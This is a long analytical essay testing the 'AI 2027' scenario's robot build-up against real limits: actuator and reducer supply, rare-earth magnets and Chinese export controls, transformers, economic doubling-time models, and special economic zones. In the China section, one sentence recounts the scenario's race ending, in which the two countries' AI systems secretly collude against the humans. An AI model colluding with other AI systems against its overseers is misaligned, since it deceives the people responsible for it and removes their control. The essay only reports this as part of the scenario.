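An actuator usually contains a servo motor, an electric motor that a controller can drive to an exact position and hold there. An encoder measures how far the joint has turned, so the controller can correct errors. Manufacturers build the motors from copper coils and permanent magnets, much as they do for electric cars, and plenty of companies know how to make them.

Small motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Humanoids use three kinds. Robot makers use planetary reducers, in which several gears circle a central one, for joints that carry a lot of weight, such as those in the thighs. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, have an off-centre disc that rolls inside a ring of pins. Strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and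 fingers. The motor flexes a thin steel gear against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the flexible gear has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor moves the joint by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times to turn the joint once.

Strain wave reducers are gears that must be accurate to within micrometres. A small group of companies, including Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and the Chinese firm Leaderdrive, makes most of them. McKinsey says these companies are slow to expand production because it requires dedicated tools, precise measuring equipment and long tests before customers accept the product.

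Some robot joints need a straight push instead of a turn. A planetary roller screw provides it by packing threaded rollers between a central screw and a nut, so that many threads share the load. SKF and a few Asian companies make these screws, and buyers face long waits. Ball screws do a similar job with steel balls and are much more common, because factory machinery uses them too. But Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

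Torque sensors measure twisting force, which lets a robot detect that a screw has jammed or that its grip is about to crush an object. The most capable kind measures pushes and twists in all three dimensions. Few companies make it, including ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot, and they have automated little of the work. Each sensor needs careful calibration, so making ten times as many would require far more calibration equipment as well as more machining.

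### How many humanoids suppliers could support today

Denain and Rivière estimated, for each kind of part, how many humanoids the world could make if the entire supply went into them. For example, the robot in their parts list needs six planetary reducers, and factories produce about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. The last column of the table shows how much the output of each part would have to grow if AI 2027's 12 million robots a year were all humanoids.

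| Part | Humanoids a year at current output | Growth needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | about 10 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | about 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8 times |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | about 5 times |
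| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | about 3 times |
| Servo motors | about 4.5 million | about 3 times |

Cameras, ordinary bearings and batteries are not a problem. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

If only a tenth of AI 2027's robots were humanoids, the zones would need parts for 1.2 million humanoids a year. Current suppliers could just about provide the sensors and screws, but output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would still have to more than double. The shortage would be worse in practice, because other customers need these parts too. AI 2027's total also includes a lot of factory equipment, and industrial arms have reducers in their joints, so the zones would need reducers for those as well as for humanoids.

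McKinsey disagrees with Denain and Rivière about which reducer is the worst problem. It thinks cycloidal reducers are easier to scale than strain wave ones because cycloidal reducers are used in more industries and have looser tolerances. Denain and Rivière compare current world production of each, while McKinsey considers how hard it would be to make more. McKinsey's approach is more useful for a build-up that has to happen within a year, but its article gives no estimate of how fast output of either could grow.

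### Hands make the shortage worse

Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a fairly cheap humanoid without very dexterous hands. It includes 22 reducers, 12 of them strain wave. Tesla's current Optimus has many more actuators in its hands. Denain and Rivière put the number at about 50 in each hand, while McKinsey puts it at 50 in both hands combined.

If every hand actuator needed its own strain wave reducer, the current output of about 12 million a year would be enough for roughly 190,000 humanoids on McKinsey's count, or 107,000 on the higher count, instead of a million. Existing factories might not be able to support even those numbers, because finger reducers are much smaller than the ones they usually make. This is a worst case, since some designs move fingers with other mechanisms.

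In Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*, Elon Musk calls robot hands "shockingly difficult". He says it is very hard for a robot to be precise and forceful at the same time, as when driving a small screw into wood. He also says touch sensors tend to break after a few thousand uses. Superintelligence might solve the precision and force problem with better control software, but the sensors' durability depends partly on their materials, so improving it would require physical tests.

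Robots can do a lot without such hands. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot software, has done precise work with simple grippers, and Denain and Rivière don't expect warehouses or light manufacturing to need full dexterity. The zones could presumably start with grippers too, but their robots would then lack the human-level dexterity of those in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

### How fast suppliers could expand

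Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are about a thousand times looser. Chinese companies are already investing heavily in them and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière expect current plans to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. If demand for robots jumped, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

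So far, suppliers have had little reason to build large factories for humanoid parts, because they want large orders first and robot makers can't sell many robots until parts become cheaper. According to The Robot Report, the American company Figure claims that its suppliers could make parts for 100,000 robots, including 3 million actuators, within four years. AI 2027's zones would produce that many robots in three days. But a government that guaranteed to buy millions of robots would give suppliers a reason to expand immediately, which is one advantage the scenario has over today's market.

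Denain and Rivière combine the limits on parts with the time it takes to build factories. They suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030.

| Robot | Achievable | Plausible but harder | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
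| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

They call the lowest range for humanoids "clearly achievable". Building more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

In AI 2027, robot production reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028. If all of these robots were humanoids, the zones would need more humanoids than Denain and Rivière consider plausible, at least two years before the date of their forecast. If a tenth were humanoids, the zones would need slightly fewer than the number Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, but still two years early.

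These estimates assume ordinary managers. If superintelligence made the whole process five times as fast, three years would shrink to about seven months, and 12 million humanoids by the end of 2028 would no longer look absurd. But the speed-up would have to reach every important supplier, including those outside the zones, where the AI isn't in control.

It would also have to reach the companies that make machine tools. To multiply its output by 24, a reducer maker needs many more machines to cut, grind and measure gears, and those machines also contain precision screws, bearings and guides. THK, for example, makes guides and screws for both robots and machine tools. A sudden order for both would make the shortage worse before the new machines relieved it. A good planner might send the first parts to toolmakers and accept fewer robots in the first months, but AI 2027's slowdown ending has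 only four or five months to spare.

### Magnets from China

The materials for the motors are also in short supply. The strongest small motors contain magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare earth, one of 17 metals that are hard to separate from their ores. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of refining and magnet processing.

A humanoid needs about 30 motors and 4.5 kg of these magnets, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026). The figures come from an analysis favourable to REalloys, a company that wants to sell rare earths from outside China, so they may be unreliable. At that rate, 12 million humanoids would need 54,000 tonnes of magnets. Motors that run hot also need a little dysprosium or terbium to keep their magnets from weakening, and the United States imports all its supply of both.

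China has used this position repeatedly since late 2024. The dates in the table come from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

| Introduced | Chinese restriction | Position in December 2026 |
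|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

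The October 2025 rules would have gone much further than ordinary export controls. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), explains that foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to sell some products made outside China from Chinese rare earths. Antena 3 puts the threshold at 0.1% Chinese material.

Musk says the April 2025 licences delayed Tesla's Optimus robot by two or three months and left the company with "robots with no arms", because the arms needed the magnets. Tesla was making very few robots at the time, so the quantity of magnets must have been tiny. A similar delay would use up about half the time that AI 2027's slowdown ending allows.

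China has since extended its controls to robots themselves. From 29 December 2026, exporters need licences for certain legged robots, related software and powerful joints, according to The Standard's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*. The controls apply to joints with more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of weight, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026). These limits probably cover the hips and knees of strong robots, but not the joints of small robots made for shows. Exporters also need licences for knowledge, including how to design dexterous hands.

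The United States has its own restrictions. In July 2026 it barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, though not models it had already approved, according to 444's *Betiltja az Egyesült Államok a kínai humanoid robotok importját* (2026), which cites the BBC. American zones therefore couldn't buy the latest Chinese robots unless the government changed the rule.

They could try to do without Chinese parts, but this would be expensive. Dir.bg's *Китай затруднява плановете на Илон Мъск за хуманоидния робот Optimus* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that removing them would raise the cost of an earlier Optimus from about $46,000 to $131,000. For 12 million robots, the difference would be about $1 trillion a year. AI 2027's investors put trillions into the zones, so they might pay it, but the estimate doesn't cover how long new suppliers would take to appear. Tesla, however,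 was building a team in China in the spring of 2026 to work with makers of motors and sensors, Huang (2026) reported in *Under the skin of America's humanoid robots* for The Wall Street Journal.

An arms race would make all of this harder for the American side. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted by VOA, points out that China kept its ban on exports to American military users when it suspended other restrictions. In AI 2027, both governments set up their zones to speed a military build-up, so China could treat magnets for the American zones as military exports and block them under its existing ban.

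China's zones would have shortages too. Chinese robot makers depend on foreign suppliers for the best ball screws and on the American company Nvidia for computing. In AI 2027's race ending, the two countries' AI systems secretly agree to help each other against the humans, so they might keep parts moving between the countries. The scenario doesn't cover whether they do.

### New mines and magnet plants

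MP Materials, an American rare earth mining company, is the clearest example of an alternative to China. Its chief financial officer told investors in December 2026 that robot makers were asking for magnets from outside China, according to MarketBeat's *MP Materials Sees Robotics Demand Grow*. The company expects to have the capacity to make 10,000 tons of magnets a year once it has built a new plant and expanded another. That would be enough for about two million humanoids a year, at 4.5 kg of magnets per robot, if none went to carmakers and Apple, which have also signed up as customers. The US government has agreed to buy everything the new plant makes, so it could insist that robots come first.

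That would cover AI 2027's needs if a tenth of the robots were humanoids and the other machines used few magnets, but it would fall far short if all the robots were humanoids. The new plant also doesn't exist yet.

Mines and refineries are slower. Western governments are paying companies to refine critical minerals and restart dormant sites, but according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), none of these projects was likely to reach a useful scale within a year, and meaningful output was probably years away. A new mine would presumably take longer than a restart, because somebody has to prove that the ore is there and build roads and processing plants. In 2028, the American zones would therefore have to rely on existing mines, stockpiles and metal taken from other products.

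### A computer for every robot

Each humanoid also needs an onboard computer to control its balance and respond quickly to what it sees. Many makers buy Nvidia's Jetson modules, and MERICS lists UBTech, Galbot, Unitree and AgiBot among the first customers for the newest version. American export controls have not focused on these chips so far, but MERICS warns that this could change as the chips become more powerful.

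McKinsey doesn't expect a shortage of robot chips. It thinks the hard part is getting several computers to control dozens of joints safely. That is largely a software problem, which a superintelligence should be able to solve. Tesla adapted the computer from its self-driving cars for Optimus, so a planner could also free up chips for robots by making fewer cars.

A commenter on thezvi points out that each chip takes several months to get through a chip plant, which sets a minimum delay. Chips for robots that leave the factory in June 2028 would have to enter production around the start of that year, before OpenBrain buys its first car plant. Unless somebody had ordered them in advance, the first robots would have to use chips that other customers were expecting.

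### Waiting for electricity

The robots themselves would need little power. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kW each, 12 million robots running day and night would use 3.6 gigawatts, less than 1% of average American electricity use. The factories, smelters and chip plants needed to make them would use more. But a converted car plant already has a grid connection, so electricity should be a smaller problem for the first robots than for the new industrial zones that follow.

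A new factory of any size needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then run machines. In the United States, the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, according to a spring 2025 survey cited in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units had reached up to four years, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) still reported waits of more than three years.

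Transformer manufacturers are expanding slowly. Hitachi Energy is spending more than $1 billion in the United States, and its new Virginia plant should open in 2028. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) reports that the mills that make the special steel for transformer cores are already at capacity. Dunlop, who runs a company he co-founded, argues that the grid is held back by a lack of equipment rather than a lack of ambition or investment.

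Some brokers dispute that transformers are scarce. They told POWER that the problem is how utilities buy them. Brokers have an interest in this view, because they make money by finding equipment for impatient customers. If they are right, a superintelligent buyer might save years by searching every warehouse and redesigning substations around whatever it found.

### What money can and can't buy

In discussions of AI 2027 on thezvi, several commenters argued that money wouldn't remove these delays. One wrote that "spot prices don't build transformers", meaning that an AI company can buy somebody else's electricity, but doing so doesn't create a new substation. Another, who works in infrastructure, thought such forecasts ignored physical limits and said a new grid connection took longer than the two and a half years between AI 2027's publication and the point where its story splits. A commenter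 also claimed that, as far as they could tell, nobody who works with physical things expects a rich economy to grow by 10% or more a year any time soon.

These are blog comments, not studies, and many of them concern power for the data centres required before superintelligence arrives in AI 2027. Still, they expose a gap in the argument that the zones could buy whatever they lacked.

Other commenters replied that AI companies could easily outbid everybody else, buy out existing contracts and get permits quickly once enough money was at stake. They are probably right about electricity. Some transformer buyers already pay extra to reserve a place in a factory's schedule before they have chosen a site. A zone that needed a small share of the country's transformers could get them first, making other customers wait longer.

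The zones could get all the cameras, batteries and computer chips they wanted by outbidding other buyers, because the world already makes enough of them. But the world makes only 3 million planetary reducers a year, so outbidding couldn't get the zones the 72 million they would need.

### Designing around the shortages

AI 2027 answers that superintelligences would design robots that are better and cheaper to make than today's, and would redirect raw materials from consumer goods, as governments did in the Second World War. The zones wouldn't need their own mines until their economy was as large as the human one, and by then their factories would have made huge numbers of mining robots and solar panels. On this plan, the time it takes to open a mine would matter much less in 2028 than later.

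Redirecting goods would help most with motors and magnets. McKinsey notes that the motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics in humanoid robots overlap with those in electric cars. If the zones converted a tenth of the car industry, they could use the magnets those factories would have put in electric cars, and a wartime government could take more magnets from other factories.

The car industry might help with reducers too. Carmakers produce millions of automatic transmissions, which contain planetary gears. Robots need greater precision, so the factories would probably need new grinding and measuring machines, but they already have experienced gear makers and a supply of steel. McKinsey describes one large car-parts supplier that had no involvement with humanoids and became an important supplier of their actuators in under two years. If superintelligence could make that kind of switch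 happen five times as fast, it would take less than five months.

Redesigning the robots could save even more parts. A robot on wheels doesn't need the reducers in a humanoid's legs, and one with grippers doesn't need finger joints. Designers can also replace a reducer with a larger motor that turns the joint directly, but larger motors usually need more magnets, so this would ease the shortage of reducers while worsening the shortage of magnets. Some electric cars use motors without rare-earth magnets, but these tend to be heavier for the same torque, which is a serious drawback in an arm that has to lift its own weight.

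The planners would probably combine these methods, using wheeled robots and fixed machines for most of the work and a small number of humanoids for the rest. They could then reach AI 2027's total with far fewer reducers. They would also have to test several new joints and motors at once, and a gearbox from a converted transmission plant might wear out after a few months in a robot's knee.

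## Whether a robot economy could double every year

Worn-out gearboxes would slow the first robots, but AI 2027's zones are also supposed to keep growing after that, doubling their economy in about a year without outside help. The robots would have to build more robots, plus the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them.

### A factory's weight in cars

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the one-year figure on car factories. They argue that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might copy itself about as fast if it had enough raw materials.

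Their example is Tesla's Gigafactory Shanghai, which makes 750,000 cars a year. At about two tons each, that is 1.5 million tons. To guess what the factory itself weighs, they compare it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh:

365,000 × 4.5 / 2.77 ≈ 593,000 tons

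A skyscraper needs stronger supports than a factory, so the factory probably weighs less than 593,000 tons. Even if it weighed that much, it would produce its own weight in under five months.

The arithmetic is fine, but an assembly plant doesn't turn ore into cars. It buys steel, glass, motors and chips from suppliers, which depend on mills, mines and power stations. A robot economy would have to copy all of these too. If together they weighed four times as much as the assembly plant, the whole system would weigh about 3 million tons and would need two years to produce its own weight in cars.

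Cars also aren't factory equipment. A system that made only cars could never build a second factory, because it couldn't make presses, furnaces or machine tools. Measuring by weight also counts a ton of concrete floor the same as a ton of precision grinding machines. Most of a factory's weight is probably the building, which is the easy part to copy.

### Capital and output

Economists make a similar comparison in dollars. If robots have ended the shortage of workers, an economy's growth depends roughly on how much it reinvests and how much capital it needs:

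g = s/v − δ

Here g is annual growth, s is the share of output the economy reinvests, and δ is the share of its capital that wears out each year. The capital-output ratio, v, is the value of buildings and equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year.

Suppose the ratio v is 3, roughly the figure for a whole country, including its houses, shops and roads. If the country reinvested everything and 5% of its capital wore out each year, it would grow by 1/3 − 0.05, or about 28% a year, and take nearly three years to double. To double in one year, it would need a v of about 0.95. The formula works in yearly steps, so it assumes that new equipment starts producing the following year. If equipment started producing immediately, a v of about 1.35 would be enough.

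Industry needs less capital relative to its output than a whole country does. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the text prints billions, evidently by mistake), a capital-to-output ratio of about 2.1. The table shows doubling times in years, assuming 5% of capital wears out annually.

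| Capital per dollar of yearly output | All output reinvested | Half reinvested | A fifth reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 42 |
| $2.10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| $0.95 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The middle row is a little optimistic for factories, because machines wear out faster than buildings. If 15% of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take about two and a half years even if everything were reinvested. The manufacturing ratio also leaves out mines and power stations, as the weight comparison does.

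### Forethought's three phases

AI 2027's appendix recommends *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier treatment of this subject from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society. This self-described rough research note divides the build-up into three phases.

In the first phase, AI directs human workers. Forethought guesses that coaching could double what an average worker produces, better organisation could triple what a firm produces, and office workers could double the manual workforce by moving into it. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. Forethought based the first two guesses on studies of how far the best workers and firms outperform the average. But the best firms also tend to have better equipment, which Forethought only partly allows for. Twice as many workers would also need more tools, and one reader doubted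 that so many office workers would take manual jobs. A tenfold increase within a year seems optimistic.

In the second phase, robots replace the workers, and networks of factories build more factories, though no single robot has to be able to copy itself. In the third phase, extremely small machines do the building, because small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones. Forethought's later podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this phase "atomically precise manufacturing".

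Forethought estimates the doubling time for the second phase in two ways. The first starts from the manufacturing ratio, which implies about two years, and assumes that superhuman management could make doubling two to four times faster. The second is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and got twice as much done per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a $100,000 price in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would have to build new factories instead of renting old ones, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

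The note's main text puts the first doublings at around a year, but the appendix with the calculations concludes "a few years". One reader, who expected roughly the pace of AI 2027, thought Forethought was predicting a pace two to four times slower.

Forethought also expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the number of robots would rise eightfold in three years and 64-fold in four and a half. Most of the acceleration would come too late to help fill AI 2027's zones by early 2030.

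### Counting every supplier

The most thorough estimate comes from Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder works for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and is a physicist by training, not an economist. His argument is general, not a reply to AI 2027. He assumes AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, but not superintelligence or further inventions.

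Binder uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. This corrects the main fault in the car-factory comparison. The tables include the steel in a car, the coal that went into the steel, and the machines that dug the coal. The first part of his online series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, sets up the problem like this:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

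The list x gives the output of every industry. Some of it (Ax) goes into making other goods, and some (Dx) replaces worn-out equipment. Nobody consumes anything, so the rest (gKx) provides the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Binder finds the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible, a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. With only one industry, the equation reduces to the capital-output formula above.

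The next table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds another cost or delay to the row above.

| | Today's working hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Machines never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and deliveries take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
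| The economy reinvests a little over half its output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two columns. If it reinvested everything, it would therefore double in roughly a year, as AI 2027 says. This is good evidence for the scenario's figure, especially since Binder assumes less capable AI. His result also fits a finding by the economists Trammell and Korinek that machines able to replicate themselves would raise growth dramatically, even if AI didn't automate research.

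Binder's economy can grow much faster than the first row of the capital-output table implies because it builds almost nothing for people to live in or enjoy. Construction, machinery and basic metals account for 43% of its output, compared with about 6% of America's today. Vehicle makers account for another 6%. A zone of converted car plants would therefore start with only a small part of what it needed to be self-sufficient.

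The calculation also shows why a robot's payback time is a poor guide to growth. Binder's robots cost $30,000 and pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy that makes them takes about a year to double, because robots are only 1.4% of its output and most of the work is in building everything else. This weakens Forethought's second estimate, even though that estimate happens to give a similar answer.

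The tables use broad categories, which can hide shortages of specific parts. For example, they count gearboxes, which robot makers may run short of, together with much simpler parts. They could also hide a shortage of advanced chips. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chips might be the main bottleneck, because they are so complex to make and new capacity takes so long to build. Binder doubts this, since chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he says he hasn't studied the question in detail.

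Oil could run short too. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. If the economy ran on solar or nuclear power instead, at the costs expected in 2030, it would take about a year and a half to double, not counting construction delays.

### Cheaper machines and longer waits

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for ways to reduce the capital an automated economy needs, using only methods that exist or once did. He is most confident about removing things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. AI could also run average plants more like the best ones, although he thinks it could close only about a third of the gap between them.

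Firms would also have less reason to build things to last. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to run for 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger industry, so a cheaper machine that soon wore out might be a better use of steel. Older methods could become attractive again, because they used more workers and less machinery, and robots would cost about 8% as much as the workers they replaced. Binder suggests that a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better choice than a modern one with five.

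Binder's central estimate, with these changes, is that the economy could double in four to eight months if it reinvested everything. But faster growth makes delays more costly. In his simplest example, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate without delays and L is the time before new capital starts producing. A six-month delay would lengthen an eight-month doubling time to about a year, and a four-month doubling time to about seven months. Better machines still speed up growth, but the time it takes to construct buildings increasingly limits it.

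Binder assumes that AI removes every regulatory delay and that crews build as fast as the fastest projects on record. He also leaves out order backlogs, including those for transformers, because they don't reflect how long the equipment takes to make. This is reasonable for an economy that has grown fast for years and built enough transformer factories, but AI 2027's zones would have done neither by 2028.

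### Solar panels, insects and algae

AI 2027 suggests that a robot economy might eventually double in only weeks. One objection, which a reader also raised against Forethought, is that today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them. An economy that runs on these panels can't grow faster than they can replace that energy.

Binder addresses this problem in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* by designing a solar power system that robots could build quickly, with thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25. Short-lived panels need far less protective material, so they take less energy to make. Including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. After accounting for the factories that build it and the delays between steps, Binder finds that solar power could double every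 ten days to a month.

The whole economy may not be able to double that fast. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder assumes decades of engineering progress, which a superintelligence would have to achieve much sooner. In his model of an economy that still uses present-day methods, free energy shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five or six, because the economy also needs steel and machine tools. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be even harder to speed up because their supply chains are much longer.

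Living things already reproduce this fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention insects that double in weeks and imagine engineered algae that double twice a day until they cover the oceans. Forethought adds that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows such speeds and that complicated bodies, with muscles and brains, can grow from common materials without a factory.

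Organisms that double quickly are weak evidence of when engineers could match them. Epoch AI calls the fruit fly a nice existence proof but weak evidence about AI. A rat colony can double in six weeks only if it has enough food, so it depends on fields and sunlight much as a car plant depends on its suppliers. Algae make their own food, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Superintelligent designers might combine the growth speed of algae with the abilities of a factory, but nobody has a design from which we could estimate a date, and AI 2027 treats this as a later possibility.

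### Starting from today's economy

AI 2027 expects trade with the human economy to speed up the zones a lot at first and less later, which makes sense arithmetically. Suppose a zone started with $1 trillion of equipment, doubled it every year and received another $1 trillion from outside at the end of each year. It would have $3 trillion after one year, $7 trillion after two and $15 trillion after three. Its equipment would triple in the first year but only slightly more than double in the third.

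But the outside economy would have to supply the equipment. Binder says Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which leaves roughly $6 trillion a year for investment, and most of that replaces things that have worn out. A zone that took $1 trillion would use a sixth of that year's investment. It would also need a much larger share of the country's machine tools, which few factories make.

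For this reason, Binder expects a slow start. In his model of the transition from today's economy, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, which is comparable to AI 2027's total but later. Overall production takes several years to double. At first, physical goods become more expensive because investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. The model doesn't account for superintelligence inventing better methods, which might shorten the transition.

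A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair point, because the growth rates show how fast an economy could grow once it had full automation and the right mix of industries. AI 2027's zones would have neither in early 2028, when people would still be installing the machines.

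### Who would go without?

All the fastest figures assume that the economy reinvests nearly everything. Binder estimates that if it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.3-fold in two years, compared with fourfold if it doubled every year.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why anyone would want an economy to grow that fast, since people can buy only so many cars. Another replied that governments in an arms race, or leaders with grand ambitions, can always want more. Binder, like Scott Alexander, thinks a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. By Binder's figures, if two countries started with equal economies and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first economy would be about twice as large as the second after two years.

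Ordinary people inside the zones might not have to give up much. Robots don't need houses or holidays, and the human workers in AI 2027, though highly paid, would be few compared with the population outside. Most of the sacrifice would fall on that outside population, who would pay more for cars and other goods while the zones bought up steel and machinery. A wartime government could impose these sacrifices for a while, but they would be harder to justify after several years, especially to people who had lost their jobs to the same machines.

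The arms race gives governments a reason to reinvest, but it also slows growth, because tanks and missiles don't build factories and so count as consumption here. AI 2027's zones make both weapons and consumer goods. If each took a quarter of the output, the zones would reinvest the other half and double every 20 months. For the zones to double in a year, both governments would have to postpone most of the weapons they created the zones to build, and each would have to trust the other to do the same.

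## Whether special economic zones could remove the legal delays

Either government would have to create its zones before it could reinvest anything in them. A special economic zone usually has its own administrator and a list, often short, of national rules that don't apply there. Many zones offer lower customs duties and taxes and a single office that issues permits, but the ordinary courts and most safety laws still apply. The United States has had foreign-trade zones since the 1930s, and many of its car plants are in them. These zones reduce customs duties but don't exempt a factory from building codes, pollution limits or labour law.

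AI 2027 requires much more, because its zones waive red tape in general and put an AI in charge of planning. In the slowdown ending, both governments announce the zones in February 2028, and the zones are running by May. The scenario doesn't name the laws the governments suspend or the powers they use to do it. An AI couldn't easily hold public office, so a human administrator would presumably sign whatever it recommended.

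### Car plants first, deserts later

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligence might at first have to use existing car factories, with human workers in a normal city, probably somewhere like Detroit. Small zones covering a few blocks might help at that stage. He thinks zones on spare land would come later, and that a superintelligence could fill any such land with factories, even a random desert.

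This order makes sense, because a desert has no presses, workers or substations. It also means the first robots would come from places where city, state and federal rules all apply. Clearing even a small area in such places can be slow. In 1981 Detroit took a neighbourhood of about 4,200 people for a new General Motors plant. Michigan's highest court approved the plan that year, but the plant didn't open until 1985. The court reversed itself in 2004, so Michigan cities can no longer take homes merely to help a company expand. A zone drawn around an existing factory would avoid most of this trouble.

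### What happened in Shenzhen

Supporters of zones usually point to Shenzhen, which was a mostly rural area beside Hong Kong when China chose it for one of its first four zones.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Work begins on an industrial area at Shekou |
| 1980 | China's legislature approves rules for the zone |
| 1985 | Builders finish a 53-storey tower, having added a floor every three days at their fastest |
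| 1987 | The city holds China's first auction of land-use rights |
| 1991 | The airport opens |
| 1994 | The motorway to Guangzhou and the first reactor at nearby Daya Bay begin operating |

Douglas Zeng, a World Bank economist, put Shenzhen's growth at 58% a year from 1980 to 1984, when China as a whole grew by about 10% a year. An economy growing at 58% a year doubles about every 18 months. This supports AI 2027 more than its critics might expect, because ordinary officials and managers achieved it without advanced AI.

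However, Shenzhen started with an output of only 270 million yuan, about $180 million at the official exchange rate. It could import machines, money and managers from Hong Kong, and workers from the rest of China, without much effect on either. AI 2027's zones would start with a tenth of the American car industry and would soon be competing with everyone else for machine tools. Shenzhen's growth also slowed as its economy got larger. According to official figures, its output grew by an average of about 21% a year from 1980 to 2019, a rate that doubles output in a little under four years.

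Shenzhen's population grew faster than its largest public works could be built. The city had a little over 300,000 residents in 1980, nearly 900,000 in 1985 and more than 17 million in 2020. The 100,000 to 190,000 people that AI 2027's humanoid factories might need are few by comparison, but Shenzhen had five years to house its first half a million newcomers. The city also took 14 years to get a motorway to the provincial capital. Its early factories managed without one because they made light goods such as clothes and toys, and Hong Kong's port was close by.

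### Why most zones are not Shenzhen

The United Nations' trade and development agency counted nearly 5,400 special economic zones in 2019, most of them little known. The economists Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong studied 346 zones in 22 emerging countries, using the brightness of their lights at night to measure economic activity. They found that zones did not reliably grow faster than the countries they were in, and that fast early growth was hard to sustain. Larger zones and those near big markets tended to do better, while more generous tax breaks made little difference.

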